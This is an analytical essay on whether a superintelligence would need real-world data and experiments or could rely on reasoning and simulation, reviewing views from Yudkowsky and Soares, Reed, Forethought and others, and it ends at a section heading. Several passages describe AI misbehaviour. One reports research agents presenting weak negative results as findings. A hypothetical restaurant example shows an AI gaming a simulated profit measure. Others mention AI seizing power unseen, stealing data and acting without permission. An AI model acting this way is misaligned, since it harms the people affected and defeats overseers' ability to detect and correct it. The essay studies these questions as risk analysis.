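# How much real-world data a superintelligence would need, and whether simulation can replace experiment

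## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. People who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how much such a system would need to observe and experiment in the real world before it could act effectively, and about whether computer simulation could replace the experiments.

Suppose developers train an AI system on most of the text on the internet, including textbooks, patents and parts catalogues. The system runs in a data centre and has no body or laboratory. Someone asks it for a machine, it produces drawings, and a workshop follows them. Does the machine work the first time?

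Anthropic's AI model Claude has already designed three prototypes that worked without any fixes to their circuitry, according to the company's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026): a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet. A little over a year earlier, the Claude models that the company tried could not reliably lay out a circuit board. The devices are still early prototypes, and EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) points out that building them does not establish that they would survive long use or pass commercial certification.

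OpenAI announced a similar exercise the same month, in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) that two employees used the model GPT-6 Astra to design a gadget for talking to the company's coding agent. The design took under a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in under a month. Preparing the gadget for mass production would take several more rounds of review, because Astra's designs did not always account for what the factory could make, tolerances (how far a part may stray from its drawn size) or assembly details.

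Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a hobby project in which Claude designed a small music synthesiser, including its software, in about thirty minutes. The project needed only a few measurements from the physical world, but the parts' documentation did not contain them. Svensson measured the parts when they arrived and made a small revision to the board. The finished module worked when Svensson powered it up, though its knobs sit too close together.

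Jet engines have been harder. MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 31 undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small one, with nearly unlimited use of the AI models available that spring. One team relied heavily on AI to compare possible designs. Its combustor, the chamber where the fuel burns, lit on the first attempt, but in the full engine test the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized. The winning team had resisted using AI, but it also knew more about turbines at the start, so the result is weak evidence about AI itself. The first team's test does show that an engine can jam even when its combustor works.

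Circuit boards suit a designer that has learned only from reading. Their parts are standard, and manufacturers have measured and published how each one behaves, so the designer can use the results of many tests without running them. But no data sheet gives the gap between a particular rotor and its housing after a particular machine shop has cut them and the engine has heated up. *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part* (Keil, 2026) describes how errors add up in an assembly, so that every part can be within the tolerance on its drawing and the whole can still fail to fit. For example, ten plates that are each a tenth of a millimetre too thick make a pile one millimetre too tall.

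### Three questions that run together

"How much data would a superintelligence need?" can mean at least three things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

The question can be about how much data it takes to produce a superintelligence in the first place. Developers train today's models on an enormous stock of human writing, then add practice on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This may be enough to carry a system far past human ability in general, or only in coding and mathematics, where such practice is easy to provide.

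The question can also mean how much a superintelligence, once it exists, must see of an unfamiliar field before it is good at that field. A system that reasons better than anyone alive, but has never had any information about the inside of a particular shipyard, might need an afternoon of video or years of records from people doing the work.

The question can also mean how many experiments a particular plan or technology needs before it works. Here the answer depends on the technology at least as much as on the designer. The three Claude devices needed no second round of circuit design. By contrast, the AI news publication Transformer suggests in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing, because people age slowly.

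The answers can differ, since a system might need a huge amount of data to train, then learn new fields from very little, and still have to wait for a ten-year trial. So the claims that it would learn almost anything from a few examples and that it would have to wait for experiments are compatible. Transformer finds that the two camps mostly agree that serial experiments, where each one depends on the result of the last, would delay even a very capable AI. They disagree about learning, and about how much real-world data it takes.

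The question also depends on how superintelligence is defined. "Nearly every cognitive task" presumably includes running a shipyard, so on a strict reading, a system that has not mastered shipbuilding and most other trades is not yet a superintelligence. The question of how much data a superintelligence would need to learn a new field then becomes part of the question of how much is needed to produce one. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, uses a strict sense when he doubts that automating AI research would soon lead to "domain-general superintelligence". Other writers mean a system with superhuman powers of learning and reasoning that may still be ignorant of particular trades. People who agree on every prediction about a system can therefore disagree about whether it is a superintelligence.

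### The terms

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A teenager learns to drive with something like 20 hours of practice, and Transformer puts that many orders of magnitude below what the robotaxi company Waymo needed to train its cars. (The teenager has also spent some sixteen years looking at things and moving among them, which complicates the comparison.)

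A *world model* is what a system uses internally to predict what will happen next, including what its own actions would cause. A driver who brakes early on ice is using one to predict that the car will take longer to stop.

A *simulation* is a computation that imitates how some part of the world behaves, using written equations or patterns learned from data. An *experiment* is an intervention in the physical or social world to see what happens. For example, Keil set a home-built drone on fire, later crashed it into a neighbour's roof, and then downloaded a flight simulator. The simulator is a simulation, and the earlier flights were experiments in a loose sense, since they weren't very deliberate.

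A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Bits can measure how much a designer does not know. Suppose designing a machine involves twenty either-or choices, and exactly one combination of them works. There are 2 to the power of 20 combinations, or 1,048,576, and identifying the right one takes 20 bits. The number of experiments needed depends on how much information each one provides. If the designer can test each choice separately, 20 tests are enough. If the only possible test is to build a whole machine and see whether it runs, the designer should expect to build about half a million of them, because each failure rules out only one combination.

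A *prior* is the set of probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before seeing the data. If a designer has already settled 17 of the 20 choices by reading, the prior leaves only eight combinations open, and 3 bits are enough to decide among them. Even building whole machines blindly would then take at most eight attempts. Much of the dispute is about how many of the choices a strong enough reader could settle in advance, and whether the last three can be settled by reading at all.

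### Where data comes from

How a learner got its data matters, as well as how much it has. Passive observation means recording what happens anyway. Suppose maintenance records show that engines that run hot fail sooner. The heat may be wearing them out, or operators may push their oldest engines hardest, and those would have failed sooner regardless. If the records leave out the engines' ages, a million more of them may not separate the two explanations. An intervention can, if an experimenter takes a set of similar engines, picks half of them at random, runs that half hotter and waits to see which fail sooner.

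A model trained on text has made no interventions of its own, but it can learn more than passive observation would reveal, because the internet is full of reports of other people's experiments. It cannot choose the next experiment, though, and it lacks whatever was never written down or published. Reed thinks a very large amount was never written down. He argues that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps themselves, so training on it is like learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. He makes an exception for computer code, because the code is itself the work.

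Synthetic data is training data produced by a computer rather than recorded from people or the world. It works well in mathematics because, as Transformer explains, checking an answer is easier than finding one. An AI can generate many problems with solutions, discard those that fail the check, and use the rest to train the next model. The value of the data depends on this check, which a computer can run by itself for a proof. Checking a claim that a rotor will clear its housing requires a test stand, or a simulation that somebody has good reason to trust.

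Some simulators have exact rules, and chess is the standard example. A chess program follows the complete rules of the game, so a winning position on the computer is also winning on a real board. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, could therefore master chess in four hours of training with no outside data beyond the rules. Nobody has such complete rules for a jet engine, let alone an election. Simulators of physical and social systems are approximations, and people need real-world measurements both to build them and to find their errors. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that "Accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data." The explainer *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* replies that many experiments don't depend on fine-grained physics that is unknown or takes too much computation to simulate,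 and that an approximate simulation can replace those experiments.

The argument that a superintelligence could use simulation instead of experiments is strong for chess and much weaker for most other subjects, and how much weaker varies by field.

### Why it matters, and who thinks what

People concerned with catastrophic risk care about the answer because it bears on how fast an AI could become dangerous, whether it could do so unseen, and whether its plans could succeed without rehearsal. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes a feedback loop in which AI designs better software, which makes more capable AI, which designs better software again. If the loop can run on computer-made data and roughly the hardware a company already owns, it might take months. If every turn needs fresh data from hospitals and factories, it will take longer and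 be harder to miss, because people there will know about the AI. If Reed is right, he argues, regulators who concentrate on what AI companies do with their models in private may therefore be watching the wrong place. Rehearsal matters because people could notice an AI's failed attempts to seize power, and they would lose that warning if its first attempt worked. Extra time matters a lot to those who expect the worst. Transformer quotes Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade Research as saying "Thank God we have more time" when AI progress fell short of the most ambitious predictions.

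Views fall into roughly three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a strong enough reasoner could use existing data, simulation and a few well-chosen tests to learn much of what people now learn by long experiment. They discuss this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that the practice has to happen in the real economy. The research organisation Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), expects data shortages to slow the software feedback loop without stopping it from accelerating.

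The sources address somewhat different questions. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is mainly about the experiments that a given plan or discovery would need, and it grants that even a civilisation of brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. Reed mainly asks how a system could become superintelligent. Forethought also asks this, and then asks how fast the resulting AI could learn everyone else's job.

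## The case that little data and few experiments would be enough

Yudkowsky made the case in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each star either brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256. People read the flickers as ones and zeros. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have 4,194,304 bits, or roughly half a megabyte.

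The bits form a grid of 512 by 256 cells, in which neighbouring cells tend to resemble each other, as in a picture. Physicists and cryptographers spend ten years studying it. Two theories survive: the grid is a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule). Nobody can ask for more data, so they test the theories on the data they have by showing the first 32 rows to bright students who have never seen the message and checking how well the students' theories predict the other 224.

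A second picture arrives after ten years, and its first 128 bits are enough to sink the automaton theories. The third, another decade later, shows how the objects accelerate and forces a major revision. The fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. By then they have worked out much of an alien physics without touching anything in the alien world. (They later take that world over, but Yudkowsky draws his moral from the pictures.)

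He concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. Yudkowsky then imagines a superintelligence that reasons perfectly from probabilities and watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he writes, it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps still behind Newton's mechanics. He adds that the machine might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, a physicist who writes as titotal takes the passage to make the stronger claim that the machine would think the theory fairly likely, and argues that a few frames could not support this.

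Since Yudkowsky invented the alien physics, the story isn't evidence of how much anyone could infer about a real one. It does illustrate his view that a great deal of thought can replace data. His characters get ten years for each picture, but a machine might need much less time. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person and do ten years of thinking in about nine hours. This is an argument about what existing hardware permits, and they don't present it as a measurement of any AI.

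### Thinking in place of testing

Faster thinking alone would not remove the wait for experiments. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. But they think experiments are more flexible than shopping, because a good enough thinker can often manage with fewer or quicker ones, and they list six ways to do this.

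Old observations often already contain the answer, and someone only has to work it out. If they don't, there may be a faster test that is just as reliable, or many fast, unreliable tests that can run in parallel. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of 25 such tests is right about 98% of the time, provided their errors are independent. But if all 25 check a drug's safety using cells in a dish, and the drug damages an organ that the dish lacks, they will all miss the harm.

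A fast thinker can also run many tests at once and work out afterwards what the combined results mean. Suppose that one of 1,000 vials is contaminated. Testing them one at a time would usually take hundreds of tests. A laboratory could instead label each vial with a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, where the first pool gets a drop from every vial whose first digit is 1, the second from every vial whose second digit is 1, and so on. It could test all ten pools on the same afternoon. The contaminated vial is the one whose number has a 1 for each positive pool and a 0 for each negative pool.

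The two remaining ways involve building something. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one by one, an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them, or one that responds to instructions sent by radio. Or it might take its ten best guesses about how the world works, build a device that would work under any of them, and skip the tests. But getting the bacterium to work may itself take experiments, and the device may fail if none of the ten guesses is right.

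*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, from the AI safety site aisafety.info, adds that experiments at the scale of molecules can be extremely fast, because nothing has to move far. It also says that an AI could consider all the technologies that might serve its purpose and choose the one that needs the least experimentation, even if human engineers would have chosen another. This second point may be the best on the list, because an AI with a broad aim, such as getting a lot of energy, can avoid whatever is slow to test, whereas someone who wants a drug against ageing may have to wait for people to age. The AI would still have to judge correctly, in advance, which technologies need little experimentation.

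In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the physical tests an AI still had to run would not hinder it much.

### Genomes, space probes and satellite clocks

They support the argument with cases from history, and some of the details need correcting.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with the goal of reading the three billion letters of human DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example of people finding bottlenecks and removing them. They write that it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, similarly reports that the project cost $2.7 billion instead of $3 billion, in 1991 dollars, and finished two and a half years early, and it gives part of the credit to a deliberate focus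 on developing technology. But most of the genome seems to have been mapped earlier than Yudkowsky and Soares say, because a working draft of the sequence was ready in June 2000, almost three years before the project ended (Ganguly, 2020, *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event*).

In the Human Genome Project, machines read the DNA, and teams of computer scientists and biologists then put the pieces in order. The working draft had 400,000 pieces, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*. Nobody deduced the genome, so this is good evidence that clever people can collect data faster, but it gives no evidence that they can manage with less. The project saved about a sixth of the scheduled time, though the original schedule may already have allowed for some improvement in the machines.

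Space probes are a better example of doing without trial and error. Programmers experiment constantly because software is easy to change. Engineers can't do that with a probe on its way to Mars, so they spend much longer getting it right beforehand and equip it with general-purpose instruments that they can put to new uses from Earth. People already experiment less when experiments are harder to run, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter designer to experiment even less. But probes still fail. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers had not perfectly anticipated what it would meet. Adler also says the book uses space missions as a warning that keeping a superintelligence under control would be like the hardest of them, only harder. The book's example and its warning are consistent if a superintelligence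 would be far better than people at getting things right the first time, but the record of human probes can't establish that.

The third case is GPS, which depends on very accurate clocks in orbit. Relativity predicts that these clocks run slightly faster than clocks on the ground, and Kaiser (2026) notes in *Secret Clocks* that ignoring this and related effects would make positions drift by more than eleven kilometres a day. Yudkowsky and Soares write that engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They conclude that a civilisation unsure of a theory can often prepare for both outcomes.

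The first GPS satellite, launched in June 1977, carried an atomic clock and a correction for relativity that controllers could switch on from the ground. According to *Relativistic Effects on Satellite Clocks*, they let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days and found that it ran fast by 442.5 parts per trillion, where relativity predicted 446.5. Then they switched the correction on.

Preparing for both outcomes worked and was cheap, but the engineers still ran the test. They arranged to do it in orbit and to act on the result at once. It also helped that there were only two possibilities to prepare for, and that physicists could calculate the size of the correction in advance.

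Engineers had the right theory but still made mistakes in applying it. Kaiser describes engineers who counted the same effect twice, and a batch of receiver chips with a bug that disabled the correction. The factory setting on early satellites left out a small term, and the specifications changed eight years after managers heard of the error. These were failures of care and calculation, and a much better engineer might avoid them without new data.

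### Einstein and the eclipse

Einstein is Yudkowsky's most important example of how far thought can go with few observations. *Einstein's Speed*, another of his 2008 essays, describes Einstein as reasoning from other laws of physics and hardly at all from the motions of planets. Einstein knew, for instance, that an object's weight is exactly proportional to its resistance to being pushed, and he suspected that this was no coincidence. He wanted a theory that explained why the two had to be proportional, agreed with his earlier work on light and motion, and conserved energy. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein had learned from the known laws what a physical law tends to look like. In the terms of the previous section, this gave him a prior that excluded most of the alternatives.

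The supplement says that the theory then went eight years without a test on new data, and that this delay "didn't block any real scientific progress". The delay was three and a half years, from November 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity, to the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when British astronomers tested it. The eight years must be counted from 1911, before Einstein had the full theory. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) explains that he predicted that year that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 0.875 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). That figure was half the correct value.

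Astronomers went to the Crimea to look for the bending of starlight by the Sun during the eclipse of August 1914, but the war and bad weather stopped them. *Einstein and the Solar Eclipses* (2026) describes another German expedition, which had perfect weather in northern Norway but was not there to measure starlight. A good measurement there would have contradicted Einstein's prediction fifteen months before he corrected it himself, so experiment might have been faster than theory.

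The supplement also says that the 1919 results "accorded precisely" with the theory. Will gives them as 0.91 and 1.13 times the predicted value, with margins of error of 0.18 and 0.07. The results were good enough to favor Einstein's figure over the older one, but they were not precise. Tests over the next two decades were little better, and Will thinks this is partly why physicists lost interest in general relativity until the 1960s. So a shortage of good tests held the subject back, at least among humans.

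Yudkowsky and Soares reply that quicker tests were possible, such as comparing clocks on satellites for less than a day. The GPS numbers support them, since the effect was thousands of times larger than the clock's instability. But physicists in 1915 had neither satellites nor atomic clocks, and Kaiser dates the first widely accepted measurement of gravity's effect on the frequency of light to 1959–60.

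Their main argument relies on Mercury's orbit rather than the eclipse. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century. Astronomers had been puzzling over the remainder since the 1850s. Einstein's finished equations gave 43, and they had no adjustable number he could have tuned to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this should have settled the matter. They call the insistence on new observations a crutch for people prone to hindsight and cheating. This seems right as a point of logic, because an old observation supports a theory as well as a new one does if nobody shaped the theory to fit it.

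The aisafety.info explainer makes the related argument that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than singling it out. With about a million equally likely hypotheses, it takes 20 bits of evidence to make one as likely as all the others combined, and another 10 bits to raise its probability to 99.9%. By this count, anyone with good reason to single out general relativity already had two thirds of the evidence needed to be confident in it.

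But people also single out wrong theories, as Einstein did in 1913. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how he and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory, which accounted for only 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and kept working on that version for two more years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, since the shortfall was disappointing but not fatal. Einstein later listed the shortfall among his reasons for giving that version up. In November 1915 he tested a new version against the same observations, using a method virtually identical to the one in the 1913 manuscript, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022).

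In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky wrote that Einstein made no mistakes that he needed further evidence to correct. When a commenter brought up the problem with Mercury, Yudkowsky answered "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein "wasn't even close" to being a perfect reasoner.

Einstein used little data, but titotal points out that detecting the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit took centuries of extremely precise work with telescopes. The discrepancy is 43 arcseconds per century, which takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Einstein wrote to a colleague that the result had given him a new appreciation of "the pedantic precision of astronomy", which he had once made fun of.

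Yudkowsky's essay already contains a reply, which is that Einstein "just used the data he already had, more effectively". Einstein did not have to repeat the measurements, however long they had taken. A superintelligence that had read the scientific literature would have them too, along with most of what anyone has published since. Even the episode of 1913 fits this reply fairly well, because the figure that counted against the earlier theory had been known for half a century.

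The reply works when the decisive measurement has already been recorded, and it is hard to say how often that happens. It had been for gravity, but nobody can have measured the gap between a jet engine's rotor and its housing if the rotor hasn't been made yet. Einstein's success is a poor guide to how often existing data is enough, because people remember those who reasoned from little evidence and turned out to be right. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky likewise warns readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed.

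## The case that an AI must practise and test in the real world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed argues that most tasks have no existing record comparable to the astronomical measurements available to Einstein, so an AI would have to gather the data in the real world. He is arguing against the forecast that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they will soon improve each other into superintelligence without leaving the data centre. He doesn't think AI systems confined to a data centre would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease, design killer drones the size of mosquitoes or manage a Fortune 500 company. Reed says he makes his claims "often flippantly", though his argument is serious.

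### Practice

Reed's premise is that AI systems become good at what they practise. He would not expect a model to outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses if training raised a single general ability. To show how AI companies add skills, he cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial, in which actions that score well become more likely). Mechanize describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that automating AI research would end this piecemeal work. He admits that skills learned this way may carry over to other tasks better than he thinks, but he would expect AI companies to have demonstrated this by now.

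AI agents' skill is uneven even within AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% when the task was checking on training runs and 25% when it was writing code to run finished models. This fits Reed's account, but it doesn't show that practice explains the difference, because some of the tasks may be harder.

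"Practice" could also mean either practice at the task itself or practice at related tasks. If only the task itself counts, the claim that practice is necessary isn't true even of people, since no first-term American president has practised being president. They have only practised related things, such as campaigning or running a state. If related practice counts, an AI might get a lot of it from code, mathematics and games, though how much would carry over is an open question. Forethought thinks that better methods of learning, at least, would transfer.

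### Writing about a task and doing it

Reed contrasts advice about a task with a record of the steps, using the card game Dominion as an example. There is plenty of Dominion strategy advice online, and Claude can write well about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed thinks this is because its training favoured advice that looks good over strategies that win. Programmers, however, have left huge amounts of code on sites such as GitHub. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching models to program as well as they do would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other tasks, such as "winning a knife fight", lack a comparable record today.

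Reed thinks better sample efficiency won't help because, for most tasks of interest, the data "does not exist at all". If a task takes a million examples to learn and only a hundred exist, a learner 10,000 times more efficient can manage, but if there are no examples, no improvement is enough. In a recording of the essay from August, Reed describes the case he has in mind as "literally zero".

It is hard to find a task for which no data exists. Knife fights appear on security cameras and in court records, and companies that raise money from investors keep the emails and contract drafts. These records are scattered, mostly private and full of gaps, but they do show people doing the task. Reed partly concedes this when he adds that the data doesn't exist "at least not in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. He also says that Europe has a "rich stockpile of data" from its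 science and industry, and advises the data's owners to use the power it gives them. So the data exists, but other people own it, and an AI company could buy it, or an AI could steal it, without spending years collecting it. Sample efficiency would then matter a great deal, because an AI that needs less data would need fewer owners to sell.

Dominion is also a poor example of missing data. Its rules are public, so a company could write a program that lets a model play against itself a million times, as AlphaZero did with chess. If Claude plays badly, it may be only because nobody has trained it to play.

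Reed's drone example is better. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. The best design presumably depends on how the other side is jamming radio signals this month and on what soldiers can repair in the field. He accepts that current AI could help people design drones faster, but he doubts that even a much later model could design a superior one by itself, without advice from someone at the front or the chance to see its first prototypes crash. This is more believable than the claim about zero data, but much weaker, because some advice and a few crashed prototypes might be enough.

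### Telling whether a skill has improved

Reed argues that an AI that simulates a task to get around missing data can't tell whether its practice is working if it has never had access to the real task. He names his essay after Goodhart's law, which he gives as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart originally put the law in terms of statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

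A company might train an AI on a simulated restaurant whose diners never notice that the fish is old. At first the AI learns useful things, such as how much food to order. After that, the easiest way to raise profits further is to serve older fish. Its simulated profits keep rising while it gets worse at running a real restaurant, and nothing inside the simulation reveals this.

Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests AI systems on fixing problems in real software projects. He reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. That is a serious flaw, but the score is still useful. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 20% to 80%, and maintainers would accept half of the passing solutions both times. The share of problems it solves to their satisfaction still rises from 10% to 40%. Goodhart's law becomes a problem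 when the share of passing solutions that maintainers would accept falls as training continues. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly describe a metric that can help improve a system until people optimize for it too strongly. A flawed test can therefore help improve an AI up to a point, and Reed doesn't show that this point comes before superintelligence. Occasional real-world checks could also show developers when to stop trusting the test.

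In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results.

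The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with another company's model, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since.

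Reed's argument doesn't fit so well with how the agents used AI reviewers. The reviewers found many of the faults in the drafts that the authors later found, and they never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. So the agents could get roughly the right verdict without asking the authors, although a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdict. The agents added caveats to the papers when they should have changed course, so more accurate grades might not have helped them much.

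The gap also appears in office work. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on a set of 100 everyday tasks, with short requests and realistic collections of emails, receipts and spreadsheets. On average, agents using leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks. AI still has trouble with messy work, but a single round of testing can't show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models, which should help settle that.

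### What only a market can reveal

Reed argues, more speculatively, that some of the data an AI would need doesn't exist until people act, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce it. He says he isn't sure he understands this argument well. He calls it a "Hayekian point", after the economist Friedrich Hayek, but notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first, when writing about socialist economies.

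Hayek argued that no one person has all the knowledge an economy depends on. Suppose a tin mine floods. The price of tin rises, and a cannery on another continent switches to glass jars. This can happen even if the cannery's owner never hears about the flood and the miners don't know that jars are an alternative. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* explains that the price compresses all that detail into something buyers and producers can use. A central planner could not get the same information from a questionnaire, partly because people often don't know what they would give up until they have to choose. Reed applies this to a simulator, which would have to model preferences and knowledge that people have not yet revealed.

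But data that doesn't exist yet may still be predictable. Forecasters predict tomorrow's temperatures quite well, and companies regularly forecast their sales, though presumably more accurately for bread than for a new kind of gadget. Reed needs the stronger claim that existing data could never be enough to predict what people will choose, and he doesn't establish it. He could find some support in financial markets, because if a model could predict next week's share prices, its users would trade on the prediction today and change the prices.

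Narayanan and Kapoor make a related, testable prediction in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people, because those teams already forecast almost as well as the available data allow.

Hayek's argument also applies best to someone who wants to replace the market. An AI running a business can use the market as everyone else does. Prices are mostly public, and Hayek's point is that a buyer needs to know little else, which suggests that a newcomer could manage with surprisingly little information about goods already on sale. For a new product, the AI would probably have to offer it and see who buys. The argument covers only some of Reed's examples. It applies to managing a Fortune 500 company but not to curing Alzheimer's disease, which doesn't depend on what anyone is willing to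 pay. A cure would need testing for biological reasons.

### Learning on the job

Reed compares a superintelligence that has just left the data centre to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, but about five minutes into the game the plan has almost nothing to do with what is happening. By the second round his fleets have been destroyed and his supposed allies are conquering his home, and he expects the AI to feel much as he does then.

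Reed considers the objection that an AI would not need a good plan if it could learn fast enough during the game. Reed replies that AI researchers shut in a data centre could not tell which learning method was best without trying the methods on a diverse set of real problems.

A company could begin to test learning speed by training a system on every kind of practice task it has except one, then counting how many attempts the system needs to master the one left out. This is a fair test because the last kind of task is new to the system. It would not show whether a system that quickly learns unfamiliar computer games would also quickly learn shipbuilding, though Reed doesn't show that it wouldn't.

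Learning more from each attempt doesn't make the attempt any shorter. Americans, for example, elect a president only once every four years. A thousand copies of an AI could work in a thousand different shops and share what they learn, but then the AI is practising in the real economy, as Reed says it must. The remaining dispute is over how much of this practice it would need and whether anyone would notice. Reed expects thousands of deployments in small shops, schools and firms like Siemens. In a footnote, he acknowledges that an AI company could instead build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. This would be slow and expensive but easier to keep private, which weakens his case for paying less attention to what AI companies do internally.

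### Slow cells and slow organisations

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made an older version of the argument in *Thinkism* (2008), named after his term for the idea that problems can be solved just by thinking about them. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature. Without a collider, he says, physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles. He accepts that computers may one day run fast simulations of a cell, but says researchers would still have to check them against real cells, which work at their own pace.

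Kelly is right that cells are slow, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for results. But "nothing new" is too strong, because Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit was new and the observations behind it were decades old. The need to wait for some results also doesn't mean that people can relax, since an AI that has to wait years for a drug against ageing might not have to wait for everything else.

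Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI thinks that people who expect a sudden leap to superintelligence have drawn the wrong lesson from computer chess, where programs kept improving long after one beat Garry Kasparov. He says accurate simulation needs a lot of real-world data, but researchers can often reuse that data. Engineers can use a simulator that predicts the airflow around many known wings to compare similar wings that nobody has built, though it will be less reliable for a wing unlike the known ones.

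Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on people and organisations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them. Each happens at its own speed, and they expect the largest effects on society to take decades. Part of their argument resembles Reed's. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Cotra restates his view that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents must operate in real conditions to learn from their failures. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be test subjects.

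But Reed thinks that using AI in the economy will make it more capable, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how long capable AI takes to change anything. In AI as Normal Technology, they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. Slow adoption limits what an AI can do with permission, but this argument applies much less to an AI that doesn't wait for permission.

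Some of these limits could also change. Kapoor and colleagues agree that clinical trials would delay new medicines even if AI discovered drugs much faster. But they complain that the discussion usually stops there, without asking whether better computer testing or different regulation could speed up the trials.

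## The case that data slows superintelligence without stopping it

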